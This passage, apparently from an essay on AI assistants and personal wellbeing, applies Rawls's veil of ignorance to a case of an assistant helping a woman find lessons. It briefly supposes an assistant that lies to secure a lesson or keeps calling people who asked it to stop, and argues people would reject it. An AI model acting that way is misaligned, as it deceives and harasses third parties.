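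Another alternative is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the woman, her friend or the other applicant would probably accept an assistant that suggests calls and looks for teachers, but she would reject one that lies to get a lesson or rings people who have asked it to stop. She could decide this without knowing whether endorsement, informed desire or enjoyment is the right account of her good.
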